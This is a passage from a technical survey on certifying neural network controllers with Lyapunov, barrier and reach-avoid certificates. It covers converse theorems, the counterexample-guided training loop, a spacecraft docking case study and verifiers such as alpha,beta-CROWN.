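Suppose a controller solves the task, and some number K of steps is enough from every initial state. If the run from x reaches the goal within K steps without meeting an unsafe state, let V(x) be the number of steps it takes. Let V(x) = K + 1 for all other states, including the unsafe ones. Each step leaves one fewer to take, so V falls by exactly 1 at every state outside the goal where V ≤ K. The conditions hold with β = K, α = K + 1, ε = 1 and m = 0, and the step bound is K, which is exact.

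A correct controller has a certificate if and only if there is a fixed number of steps within which it reaches the goal from every initial state. For example, suppose the state doubles at each step (x' = 2x), the goal is x ≥ 1, and the initial states are all x with 0 < x ≤ 1. Every run reaches the goal, but the run from 1/2ⁿ takes n steps, so no fixed number is enough for all of them and no certificate exists.

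Cases like this are rare in practice. A shared deadline exists if the closed loop is continuous, the initial set is closed and bounded, and the goal is open, meaning it excludes its boundary. If a run is inside the goal at some step, every run that starts close enough to it is also inside the goal at that step, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the initial set.

However, the step count is a poor function for a neural network to imitate because it jumps. In the halving example, it jumps from 0 to 1 at |x| = 1, from 1 to 2 at |x| = 2, and from 2 to 3 at |x| = 4. The jumps can be much larger. A spacecraft that just clips the corner of the goal may arrive at step 50, while one that starts nearby and just misses has to turn round and arrives at step 90. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the network can only replace a jump with a steep slope, and a small network can produce only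 a few steep slopes.

A smoother certificate often exists, such as V = |x| in this example. The conditions allow V to fall by more than ε in one step, so a certificate can assign the craft that clips the corner a value higher than its step count. V then drops sharply when the craft arrives.

Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, construct a continuous function for a large class of systems. They assume that the closed loop is continuous and that it has an equilibrium at 0 to which nearby runs converge exponentially fast. Their function adds up a cost along the whole future run:

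V(x₀) = γ(x₀)a(x₀) + γ(x₁)a(x₁) + γ(x₂)a(x₂) + …

The term a(x) grows like the squared distance from 0. The weight γ(x) is at least some positive constant, rises without limit as x approaches the edge of the safe set, and is infinite outside the set. Serry and colleagues prove that the sum is finite for exactly those starting states whose runs converge to 0 without leaving the safe set.

Each step removes the first term of the sum V, so V falls by γ(x)a(x). In the halving example with a(x) = x² and γ = 1, V(x) = x² + x²/4 + x²/16 + … = 4x²/3, and one step lowers it by x². Outside any fixed neighbourhood of 0, each step lowers V by at least some fixed positive amount. So if we cap its infinite values at a finite α, V is also a reach-avoid certificate for a closed and bounded initial set.

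Computing the sum exactly would require knowing every future state. Serry and colleagues instead train a network to approximate a rescaled version of it that lies between 0 and 1. They then check the network with a verifier, because the approximation may not be a valid certificate.

### Converse theorems in continuous time

Lyapunov's theorem uses a function to prove how a system behaves, and a converse theorem shows that any system with that behaviour has such a function. Meng and colleagues proved converse theorems for stability combined with safety. Their systems have the form dx/dt = f(x) + d, where f is locally Lipschitz (it does not change too abruptly between nearby states) and d is any disturbance of size at most δ. The target set A is closed and bounded, and the unsafe set U is closed and does not overlap A.

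Under these assumptions, if A is asymptotically stable and no run from the initial set ever enters U, there is a smooth function V that proves it. V is zero exactly on A, and at every state of its domain it satisfies

∇V(x) · (f(x) + d) ≤ −V(x)

for every allowed disturbance. It also rises without limit towards the boundary of its domain. A run cannot cross that boundary, because V would have to rise to infinity and it only falls. Meng and colleagues show that the domain can include every state from which the stability and safety claims are true, so in principle a certificate need not give up any of them.

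For dx/dt = −x with unsafe states |x| ≥ 8, one such function is V = x²/(64 − x²). It is zero at x = 0 and grows without limit as |x| approaches 8. Its rate of change, dV/dt, is −128V/(64 − x²), which is at most −2V.

Reach-avoid-stay tasks have a slightly weaker theorem. If the controller succeeds against every disturbance of size δ, then for any smaller size δ' a certificate exists that withstands disturbances of size δ'. An example from Meng and colleagues shows that this loss is unavoidable. The system is dx/dt = −x + x² + d with |d| ≤ 0.25. Runs start between −1 and −0.9, the goal is the interval from −0.25 to 0.5, and states with x ≥ 0.6 are unsafe. When d = 0.25, the right-hand side equals (x − 0.5)². A run from below approaches 0.5 but never passes it, so the controller succeeds. But from any state just above 0.5, the same disturbance drives x to infinity. The required certificate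 must be valid in a small neighbourhood of its target, and any such neighbourhood contains states from which x goes to infinity. This problem does not arise for any disturbance limit below 0.25.

These theorems do not provide a way to find V. The construction takes the worst value of a distance-like quantity over all future times and disturbances, which nobody can compute without already knowing how every run behaves. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, also object that a controller built from V would be undefined at the edge of the safe set, where V becomes infinite. This is more of a problem for deriving actions from V than for checking a network that already outputs them.

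### One function or two

Meng and colleagues also prove a version with two functions, a Lyapunov function for the target and a barrier function for the unsafe set. Control engineers often prefer this form because they can design the functions separately. But at some states, the action that lowers the Lyapunov function may violate the barrier function's condition.

A Lyapunov function and a barrier function are strictly compatible if, at every state except the target, some action satisfies both of their inequalities with a margin. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (2025) proves that a strictly compatible pair exists if and only if a single smooth function certifies both stability and safety. Using two functions instead of one therefore does not extend the range of tasks that engineers can certify with such a margin.

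Several recent papers combine a suitable Lyapunov function and barrier function into one function. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) merges several safety constraints into one smooth barrier candidate, then combines it with a Lyapunov function. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) gives conditions that a solver can check when actions are limited, and an explicit formula for combining the two functions.

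Wang and Krstić (2026), in *Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs*, look for a single function that depends only on a control Lyapunov function V and a control barrier function h. They found that such a function can decrease at every state and still not guarantee safety. The function must become infinite at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, so the weight it gives to the slope of h relative to that of V has to grow fast enough there. In one linear example, a weight that grows like 1/√h lets the function decrease everywhere but leaves it finite at the edge. Its sublevel sets then touch the edge, so a decreasing value no longer keeps the system away from it.

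### The obstacle in the middle

In 2016 Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana proposed a smooth combined function for steering a system to a target around a bounded set of unsafe states. Braun and Kellett, in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, argued that a smooth function of this kind can exist only if the unsafe set is unbounded. In their published note, *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”* (2020), they concluded that the original paper's examples do not satisfy its assumptions.

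In a plane, for example, suppose a round obstacle lies north of the target and a large circle surrounds both. A controller whose actions vary continuously with the state cannot steer every point on the circle to the target while avoiding the obstacle. Runs from the west pass the obstacle on its western side, and runs from the east pass it on its eastern side. As the starting point moves from west to east along the northern part of the circle, the run changes gradually, but it cannot switch sides without crossing the obstacle. So from some starting point in between, a run that avoids the obstacle passes it on neither side and never reaches the target.

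The function has the same problem. If its value is height, the target is the lowest point and the obstacle is a hill. Somewhere behind the hill, a smooth landscape has a point where the slope is zero in every direction, so no action can lower the function there.

Braun and Kellett tested the 2016 construction on a simple system in the plane with its target at the origin. With an obstacle around the point (2, 2), the combined function had a saddle point behind the obstacle, and runs that started far out on the diagonal converged to it instead of the target. When they moved the obstacle to (2, 0), the function had a local minimum behind the obstacle, and runs from a region around the axis, not just a thin line, got stuck there.

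Mestres and Cortés show that if any connected component of the unsafe set is bounded, neither a smooth combined function of this type nor a strictly compatible pair of separate Lyapunov and barrier functions exists. Controllers that solve a quadratic program at each moment can also come to rest short of the target, and *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* characterises where this happens.

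This is consistent with the converse theorems of Meng and colleagues, whose function covers only the states from which the controller succeeds and so excludes the starting points that get stuck. For a fixed controller, the obstacle is therefore primarily a control problem. If the initial states surround the obstacle and the controller is continuous, some run fails, so no valid certificate exists. If the initial states all lie to one side, a smooth certificate may well exist. The docking task avoids the problem because its unsafe states are those where the craft is too fast or too far away, and they leave no bounded hole in the safe set.

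The argument also relies on continuous motion. In a discrete-time model, a single step can jump over an obstacle, so a controller that sent every state straight to the target in one step would satisfy the reach-avoid conditions, even though a real robot would hit any obstacle in its path. Shorter time steps make this less likely, but they bring back the difficulty of choosing which side of the obstacle to pass.

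### Ways around the obstacle

Braun and Kellett address this by dropping the requirement that the function be smooth. For example, the length of the shortest safe path to the target has a ridge behind the obstacle, where the western and eastern routes are equally long. The function has a kink there but no flat spot that traps the system, because a move along either route shortens the remaining path. The controller has to pick one route, so its action jumps as the state crosses the ridge. Braun and Kellett define a class of functions with such kinks and require only that, at each state outside a neighbourhood of the obstacles, some action makes the function decrease. A ReLU network can easily represent a kink, and a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions, such as "turn left" and "turn right", can make the jump.

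Meng and Liu (2026), in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, take this approach further. The solution to their single equation is a combined function that may have kinks and covers every state from which some choice of actions reaches the target safely. They assume that, near the edge of the safe set, some action both keeps the system safe and moves it toward the target. They also point out that obstacles are only one reason for giving up smoothness. Some systems have no continuous stabilising controller even without obstacles. Braun and Kellett cite a standard example, the nonholonomic integrator, which behaves much like a wheeled vehicle that cannot slide sideways.

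If a discontinuous controller relies on noisy sensors, a robot near the ridge may keep switching between west and east and make no progress. A hybrid controller avoids this by storing its choice of route and changing it only when the other route is clearly better. The stored choice becomes part of the state, so the certificate can assign different values to the same position depending on the route.

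Engineers can also prove a weaker result, either by restricting the initial set to states on one side of the obstacle or by accepting that some starting points fail and proving success for the rest.

### When the search fails

A search for a certificate may fail because the controller is wrong, but it may also fail when the controller is correct. The controller may lack a shared deadline, or it may succeed with no margin for disturbance, as in the example of Meng and colleagues. Perhaps most often, the chosen family of functions is too small, as the linear conditions were for the braking car.

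This can happen even for the halving system. Suppose the search allows only linear functions, V = ax + b. Since 4 and −4 are initial states, V(4) + V(−4) is at most 2β. Since 8 and −8 are unsafe, V(8) + V(−8) is at least 2α, which is larger than 2β. But both sums equal 2b, so no linear certificate exists, although the controller is correct. The search succeeds if it allows networks with two ReLU neurons, because they can compute |x|.

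A counterexample from a verifier shows only that the proposed function V breaks a condition at one state. The run from that state may still reach the goal safely. Proving the controller unsafe requires an actual run from an initial state into the unsafe set.

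## How are controller and certificate trained together, and what did this achieve for spacecraft docking?

A search for a certificate can succeed only if the chosen family of functions contains one. Engineers long relied on their knowledge of the system to choose this family. Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that they usually built Lyapunov functions by hand, as energy functions based on the physics. This works for a pendulum or a braking car, but an engineer cannot tell from the physics which quantity a neural network with hundreds of weights will reduce at every step.

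### From polynomials to neural networks

A more automatic method searches for V among polynomials, using the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For example, if dx/dt = −x³ and V = x², then −dV/dt = 2x⁴ = 2(x²)². This is a positive multiple of a square, so V never rises. For more complicated systems, a computer can look for coefficients of V that make both V and −dV/dt sums of squares. This is a convex optimisation problem, for which good algorithms exist.

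*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) describes several drawbacks. The dynamics have to be polynomial, or engineers have to approximate them with polynomials. The problem grows quickly, and numerical errors make it hard to find a solution that fully satisfies the conditions. Some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

The method also has trouble finding a controller and a certificate at the same time. Suppose dx/dt = u, and we look for a controller u = −kx and a function V = ax². Then dV/dt = −2akx². This contains the product of the unknowns a and k, so the problem is no longer convex.

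Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, does not need convexity and can adjust the controller and the certificate at once. A large enough network can also approximate any continuous function. But training produces only a candidate, which someone still has to check. The check is the same whether the candidate comes from training, an engineer or a language model.

Chang and colleagues alternated between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts a controller and a network V to reduce a quantity they call the Lyapunov risk:

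average over sampled x of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt)] + V(0)².

Each term is zero when its condition holds: V is not negative, does not rise, and is zero at the target. The falsifier is a solver that searches the whole region, except for a tiny ball around the target, for a state where V is not positive or does not fall. Chang and colleagues add any such states to the training samples and repeat. They applied the method to problems such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot, and certified much larger regions than earlier methods had. Controllers with random initial weights rarely learned well, so the team started from a classical linear design.

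Fossil is a general software tool based on the same loop. Its first version, released in 2021, handled stability and safety. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added reach-avoid and other tasks, and trained controllers alongside the certificates. The controller has its own loss, which rewards motion towards the origin and does not depend on the certificate. The docking work instead trains both networks on the certificate's conditions.

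### The loop, step by step

Recall that a reach-avoid certificate V is at most β on initial states, is at least α on unsafe states, and falls by at least ε on each step from a non-goal state with V ≤ β. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* uses the following procedure to find such a V together with a controller π:

1. Train a first controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards it for docking and for staying safe.
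2. Sample many states x, and compute the next state x' = f(x, π(x)) for each.
3. Adjust the weights of V and π until the loss on the samples is zero.
4. Ask a verifier whether any state in the whole region violates a condition. If it proves that none does, stop.
5. If the verifier finds a violation, add sample states near it and return to step 3.

Computer scientists call this a counterexample-guided loop. The loss in step 3 has two parts:

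- S is the average of max(0, V(x) − β + δ₁) over the sampled initial states.
- D is the average of max(0, V(x') − V(x) + ε + δ₂) over the sampled states that have V(x) ≤ β and are neither goal states nor unsafe.

The total loss is S + 10D. D has the larger weight because the decrease condition is much harder to satisfy. An ordinary certificate also needs a loss term for unsafe states, such as the average of max(0, α − V(x)), but the docking team found a way to omit it.

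Suppose V is 0.80 at a sampled state x and 0.85 at the next state x'. This increase adds slightly more than 0.05 to the sum in D. Gradient descent can reduce that amount by changing the certificate to raise V(x) or lower V(x'), or by changing the controller so that the step leads to a different x' with a lower value.

The small positive numbers δ₁ and δ₂ are safety margins. They make training stricter than the conditions, so that states near a sample are likely to satisfy the conditions too. In the docking experiments, the verifier had to confirm a drop of ε = 10⁻⁷ at each step. Because δ₂ was just under 10⁻⁴, training aimed for a drop of 10⁻⁴, a thousand times as large.

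D leaves out states where V is greater than β, so training can make D small in an unhelpful way, by raising V above β almost everywhere. Only S counters this, because it requires V to be low on the initial states. The samples therefore have to include enough initial states.

Step 5 adds each counterexample and several points near it, because with a single new point, V might change only there and remain wrong right beside it. The docking team also made each adjustment during retraining much smaller than in the first round, to avoid fitting the new points too closely.

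### Why zero loss is not a proof

The loss measures violations only at the sampled states. In the earlier example of a system that halves its state, suppose the samples are x = 2, 3 and 4, and a network computes V = |x| except near x = 2.5, where V dips to 1.2. The loss is zero because V decreases on the steps from 2 to 1, 3 to 1.5 and 4 to 2. But the step from 2.5 to 1.25 raises V from 1.2 to 1.25. Adding samples narrows the gaps between them, but violations can still occur in those gaps.

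Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, encountered this problem with a simulated car that has to follow a straight line. They trained a controller with five hidden neurons and a barrier certificate with ten on a grid of 65,536 states. The networks first reached zero loss but failed verification. They passed after Zhao and colleagues raised the margin on the derivative condition from zero to 0.01 and trained them further.

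The certificate may have been correct despite the first failure, because the solver worked with approximations of the network. A margin also compensates for the errors in these approximations. The verified controller still steered badly. It stayed within the permitted five units of the line but settled well away from it, because the barrier conditions require only safety. Zhao and colleagues improved the steering by enlarging the margin around the unsafe states and adding loss terms for stability.

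The loop is not guaranteed to end, so in practice engineers set a time limit. Retraining changes both networks everywhere, so fixing one violation can create another. Gradient descent may get stuck before the loss reaches zero, or the network may be too small to represent any valid certificate. Some solvers also return false counterexamples, which satisfy the conditions but come within a numerical tolerance of violating them. These do not invalidate a later proof, but Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training with Hard Constraints* that they can add rounds of training.

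### The docking problem

Write (p, q) for the craft's position relative to the target, (v, w) for its velocity, and F and G for the two thrust forces, each between −1 and 1 newton. The equations of motion are

dv/dt = 3n²p + 2nw + F/m,  dw/dt = −2nv + G/m,

where m = 12 kilograms is the mass of the craft. The constant n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, about once every 102 minutes. These equations have an exact solution over a fixed time step, which gives the next state. As a formula, the speed limit is

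√(v² + w²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(p² + q²).

Full thrust along one axis accelerates a craft from rest to 0.2 metres per second in 2.4 seconds, so the controller can easily break the speed limit. Within 12 metres of the target along each axis, the orbital terms add less than one per cent of the acceleration from full thrust. The craft therefore moves almost as if thrust were the only force on it, and most of the difficulty of the proof comes from the neural networks.

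The docking team changed the original benchmark to make verification easier. Mandal and colleagues describe most of these changes:

- They cut the largest starting distance in the initial training from 150 metres to 5.
- They replaced the controller's smooth neurons with ReLU neurons, which the verifier can handle exactly.
- They removed the current speed and the speed limit from the controller's inputs, because both are nonlinear functions of the state.
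- They replaced the curved boundary of the unsafe set with a boundary made of flat pieces. The new set contains every truly unsafe state and a few safe ones, so a proof for it also covers the original limit.

The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate had two of 30 each. To check one step, the verifier needs one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, one for V(x) and one for V(x'), for a total of 160 hidden neurons.

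In each experiment the craft starts at rest in the region [−a, a], meaning between −a and a metres along each axis. A state is unsafe if the craft is more than a + 1 metres from the target along either axis or exceeds the speed limit. The team ran the loop five times independently for each task, with a limit of 12 hours per run.

### Fixing the certificate where the answer is known

With ordinary certificates, only one of 25 runs across five start regions, from [−1, 1] to [−5, 5], produced a proof. That run used the smallest region and took three hours and eight rounds of the loop.

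The team's first improvement, called filtering, sets V by hand where the right answer is already known. A short piece of code returns −10 for goal states and 1.2 for unsafe states, and calls the network only for other states. With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, 1.2 is high enough for the unsafe states, so neither training nor verification has to deal with the requirement that their values be high enough.

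Filtering also makes the decrease condition easier to learn. A network with random initial weights may assign high values to some goal states, so a step into the goal can raise V and count as a violation, even though the craft is supposed to go there. Fixing V at −10 throughout the goal makes every step into it a large decrease. The filter also lets V jump at the edge of the goal, which a ReLU network cannot do on its own.

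The verifier then has two conditions left to check. First, V must be at most β on all initial states. Second, from every safe, non-goal state with V ≤ β, the next state must be safe and must either be a goal state or have a V value at least ε lower.

With filtering, all five runs succeeded for [−1, 1] and [−2, 2], and two of the five succeeded for [−3, 3]. No run succeeded for [−4, 4] or [−5, 5]. Filtering allowed proofs for larger regions, but the method still failed at distances of only a few metres.

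### A chain of certificates

The second improvement, called composition, divides the craft's approach into stages. Suppose V₁ and π₁ form a verified pair for the start region [−3, 3]. To cover [−5, 5], the team trains a new pair, V₂ and π₂, whose goal is the region {V₁ ≤ β} certified by the first pair, together with the original docking square. The second controller only has to bring the craft into this region, and the first controller can then complete the docking. A third pair can use {V₂ ≤ β} as its goal in the same way, and so on.

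A switching rule combines the controllers. It starts with the innermost stage whose start region contains the craft's initial state, uses that stage's controller until the craft reaches the stage's goal, and then switches to the next controller inwards. Each certificate proves that the craft completes its stage in finitely many steps without entering the unsafe set. The stage number decreases at every switch, so it acts as a ranking function for the chain and guarantees that the whole journey also ends.

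The goal of a new stage has to be the set {V₁ ≤ β}, because the proof for V₁ covers every state in that set, including states where the craft is moving. The start region [−3, 3] can't be the goal because it contains only craft at rest, and a craft arriving from further out is usually moving.

The longest chain had five stages:

| Stage | Start region | Successful runs | Time of the fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
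| 1 | [−3, 3] | 2 of 5 | 61 minutes |
| 2 | [−5, 5] | 5 of 5 | 48 minutes |
| 3 | [−7, 7] | 5 of 5 | 44 minutes |
| 4 | [−9, 9] | 5 of 5 | 63 minutes |
| 5 | [−11, 11] | 5 of 5 | 129 minutes |

The total is about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest run at each stage. All the runs together took several times as much computation. With an average run at the last stage, the total would have been 7.7 hours. Even so, the chain covers a start region with 13 times the area of [−3, 3], while the attempt to find a single certificate for [−4, 4] failed after more than twice as long.

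Composition also made training more reliable. Only two of five runs succeeded when a single certificate had to cover [−3, 3], but all five did when the craft only had to reach the region already certified for [−2, 2].

However, more stages are not always better. The team covered [−5, 5] in 1.8 hours with one intermediate region, [−3, 3], and in 3.4 hours with three. Each new stage also adds the previous certificate to the verification problem, because that certificate's network now defines the goal. The team chose the regions by hand and left finding a general rule to later work.

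This proves that every craft starting at rest in [−11, 11] will dock without breaking the speed limit, provided the model is exact. The bound on arrival time is even looser than for a single certificate. If no certificate in the chain goes below −10, the bound for five stages is 550 million steps.

### Making the loss itself a proof

A loss of zero at sampled states does not prove that the certificate holds at every state. Research since 2024 has tried to fix this by computing a bound that holds for a whole set of states and including this bound in the loss.

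Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) do this for barrier certificates in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. For the unsafe set, they compute a number b such that B(x) ≥ b for every unsafe state x. The loss contains the term max(0, ε − b) with a small positive ε. If this term is zero, b is positive, so B is positive on every unsafe state. Similar terms cover the initial states and the boundary B = 0, where B has to fall. When the total loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid and no separate verification is needed.

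Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method ten times on each of 13 systems with up to nine state variables, and it succeeded every time. It was faster on average than Fossil on nine of the 13. On one system with eight variables, it took 1 second, while Fossil took 48 seconds and succeeded in only eight of ten attempts. On another, with two variables, it took 19 seconds, while Fossil took 0.1. A purely linear network never succeeded on this two-variable system, so the choice of network matters. The researchers studied only safety and did not train any controllers.

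Kong and colleagues train a reach-avoid certificate and a controller together, for systems with random disturbances. They divide the state space into cells and compute an upper bound on the worst violation in each cell. The loss adds up these bounds, so zero loss again amounts to a proof, here that the probability of success is at least a given value. The bounds are usually loose, so the loss may be positive even for a valid certificate. Kong and colleagues therefore keep splitting the cells with the worst bounds. They prove that if a network satisfies all the conditions with a margin, its loss goes to zero as the cells shrink. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

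The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In a family of test systems that needed only a certificate, the system with four variables took 61,000 cells and 71 minutes, and the one with five took 342,000 cells and 32 hours. The largest systems for which Kong and colleagues trained both the controller and certificate networks had three variables. One of these, a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft, took 23 hours.

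Another version, which uses random samples instead of cells, handled ten variables in about a minute and a half. It guarantees, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold on all but a small part of the state space, about one part in 8,000 in that test. But it doesn't show where the conditions might fail, and a run could pass through those states.

The counterexample-guided loop is therefore still used. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) applies such a loop to systems whose dynamics depend on changing parameters. The method first uses the loop to find a working controller and a candidate Lyapunov function over the whole region of interest. It then trains both networks further to enlarge the region from which the controller is guaranteed to succeed.

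None of these studies replaces the docking result. Kong and colleagues trained controllers and certificates together with full guarantees only for systems with up to three state variables, one fewer than docking has, although their systems were also subject to noise. The docking proof extends only to 11 metres along each axis, while the original benchmark lets the craft start up to 150 metres away. The docking controller has only 40 hidden neurons, and a larger one would make every verification query harder. The training loop needs at least one such query in every round.

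## How are the one-step conditions checked over infinitely many states?

To prove that V falls by at least ε from every relevant state, a verifier looks for a counterexample:

is there a state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β and V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) < ε?

If the verifier shows that no such x exists, the condition is proved. But the verifier may also run out of time or return bounds too loose to determine whether such an x exists.

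We can compare the available methods on the halving system, x' = x/2 with V = |x|. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose we want to prove that V drops by at least ε = 0.4 in one step for every x from 1 to 4. The true drop is x/2, which is at least 0.5 on this range, so the condition holds with a margin of at least 0.1.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

Once a solver has fixed each ReLU neuron to either pass its input on or output zero, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its exact minimum. In the example, x is positive, so ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0. The drop is x − x/2, which has a minimum of 0.5 at x = 1.

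With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The docking query has 160 hidden neurons, so it has up to about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Solvers avoid checking almost all of them, because bounds on a neuron's input often show that only one case is possible. Marabou, a widely used solver of this type, works on undecided neurons for as long as it can without splitting them into cases. Mixed-integer programming instead represents each neuron's case with a variable that is 0 or 1, and leaves the search to general optimisation software. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses parallel enumeration for exact Lyapunov certification of deep ReLU networks.

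These methods also need dynamics made of linear pieces. The docking equations are linear over a fixed time step, but a pendulum's equation contains a sine. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, point out that mixed-integer methods have to replace nonlinear dynamics like these with a piecewise linear approximation.

### Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic

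dReal is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. It accepts sines, exponentials and products directly. If dReal searches for a counterexample to the condition and returns "unsat", none exists and the condition is proved. Its other result, "δ-sat", means only that a slightly relaxed version of the query has a solution.

For example, no number x satisfies x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0. But if δ = 0.001, the relaxed query is x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0.001, and x = 0 satisfies it. A δ-sat verdict therefore neither proves the condition nor refutes it. A smaller δ would settle this example, but no δ is small enough when a condition holds with no margin.

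Nonlinear solvers also have trouble when one formula combines a controller, the dynamics and a certificate. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work using these solvers, including that of Chang and colleagues, produced only simple controllers and had difficulty beyond two dimensions.

### Checking a grid

A simpler method evaluates the condition at finitely many points and uses a limit on how fast the drop can change between them. Suppose the drop changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the drop at the centre of a cell is at least ε + Lr, where r is the distance from the centre to the farthest corner, then it is at least ε throughout the cell.

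In the halving system, V changes at a rate of at most 1 and a step halves all distances, so L = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 is safe. Cells of width 0.2 then work, since the drop in V at the first centre, x = 1.1, is 0.55, exactly the required 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.1. Fifteen such cells cover the range from 1 to 4. The drop actually changes at a rate of 0.5, and with that value for L, a single cell would be enough. For deep networks, simple estimates of L multiply together the largest possible growth in each layer, so they tend to be far too high, which makes the cells far too small.

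The larger problem is the number of dimensions. With 200 cells per dimension, a grid has 40,000 cells in two dimensions, 1.6 billion in four and 64 trillion in six. At a million cells per second, checking these grids takes 0.04 seconds, 27 minutes and two years.

### Bounding whole boxes of states

A verifier can compute bounds over large boxes of states and split only the boxes where the bounds are inconclusive. This method, called branch-and-bound, avoids a uniform grid.

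The crudest method bounds V(x) and V(x') separately. For x between 1 and 4, V(x) is at least 1 and V(x') is at most 2, so the drop is at least −1, which doesn't prove that V decreases. This bound is loose because it combines V(x) at x = 1 with V(x') at x = 4. If we split the range at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4, the same calculation gives a drop of at least 0.4 on each of the four pieces. The pieces are narrow near x = 1, where the condition barely holds, and wider elsewhere.

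Linear bound propagation gives tighter bounds by expressing them in terms of x. It subtracts x/2 from x and obtains x/2, which is at least 0.5 on the whole range, so the verifier doesn't need to split the range. When a neuron's input could have either sign, the verifier encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. The verifier can enclose sines and other smooth functions in the same way, and the lines fit more tightly as the boxes shrink.

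The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this technique with branch-and-bound. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and can split on the cases of individual neurons as well as on the state. Li and colleagues explain that it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, which is the main reason it scales better than the older solvers. Yang and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with a mixed-integer solver on the same trained networks for a six-variable model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft, and measured 217 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 1,935 seconds for the mixed-integer solver.

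### Lyapunov-stable neural control

Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to verify controllers that bring a system to an equilibrium. They wanted to certify as much as possible of the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

Earlier methods chose a box of states, required V to fall everywhere in it, and then certified the largest sublevel set that fitted inside. This demands a decrease even at states that the final certificate does not cover. Yang and colleagues instead check that each state x in the box meets one of two conditions:

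- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the region to be certified; or
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a fixed κ > 0, and x' is still in the box.

The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ, and it may touch the sides of the box. For example, let x' = 0.9x in the plane, let V be the squared distance from the origin, and let the box be a square with side length 2. The old method certifies a disc of area 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square, of area 4. The difference was decisive for a simplified quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane and has six state variables, because under the old condition a quick search kept finding violations during training.

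During training, Yang and colleagues looked for counterexamples with gradient-based search, which is fast but can miss some. They ran the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor. The hardest case required a quadrotor to hold its height using only lidar distance readings. A second network, the observer, estimated the state from these readings. Its estimation errors added state variables, for a total of eight, and verification took 8.9 hours.

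Shi, Li and colleagues reduced these times in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) by training networks that are easier to verify. Like Kong and colleagues, they include bounds over whole boxes of states in the loss, and split the boxes whose bounds still allow a violation. The verifier then starts from the list of boxes that training produced.

| System | State variables | Verification, counterexample training | Verification, certified training | Increase in certified volume |
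|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times |
| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

Part of the saving comes from moving work into training. For the six-variable quadrotor, training and verification together took 1.5 hours, slightly longer than the 1.2 hours with the earlier method. For the eight-variable quadrotor, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8, but without the list of boxes the verifier failed to finish in 12 hours.

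The increases in volume also correspond to much smaller increases in width. If an eight-dimensional region grows equally in every direction, it is only 1.9 times as wide when its volume is 164 times as large.

Adaptive splitting makes these proofs possible. The verifier visited 154 million boxes for the six-variable quadrotor, compared with 64 trillion cells in the uniform grid, and 2.7 billion boxes for the eight-variable one. But the number of boxes still rises steeply with dimension, and Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation. The controllers also have only eight neurons in each hidden layer.

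### The Lyapunov benchmark

The developers of α,β-CROWN turned the quadrotor problem into LSNC, a benchmark for an annual competition between neural network verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes it as 40 queries over randomly chosen parts of the state space, 20 for each of the two quadrotor models.

A later version, LSNC-ReLU, uses only linear layers and ReLU neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists one network with six inputs and 275 parameters, and 80 queries with an average time limit of about 27 seconds. The same competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The Lyapunov benchmark is difficult despite its small network because a proof has to cover every state in a large region, whereas an image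 query usually concerns small changes to one picture.

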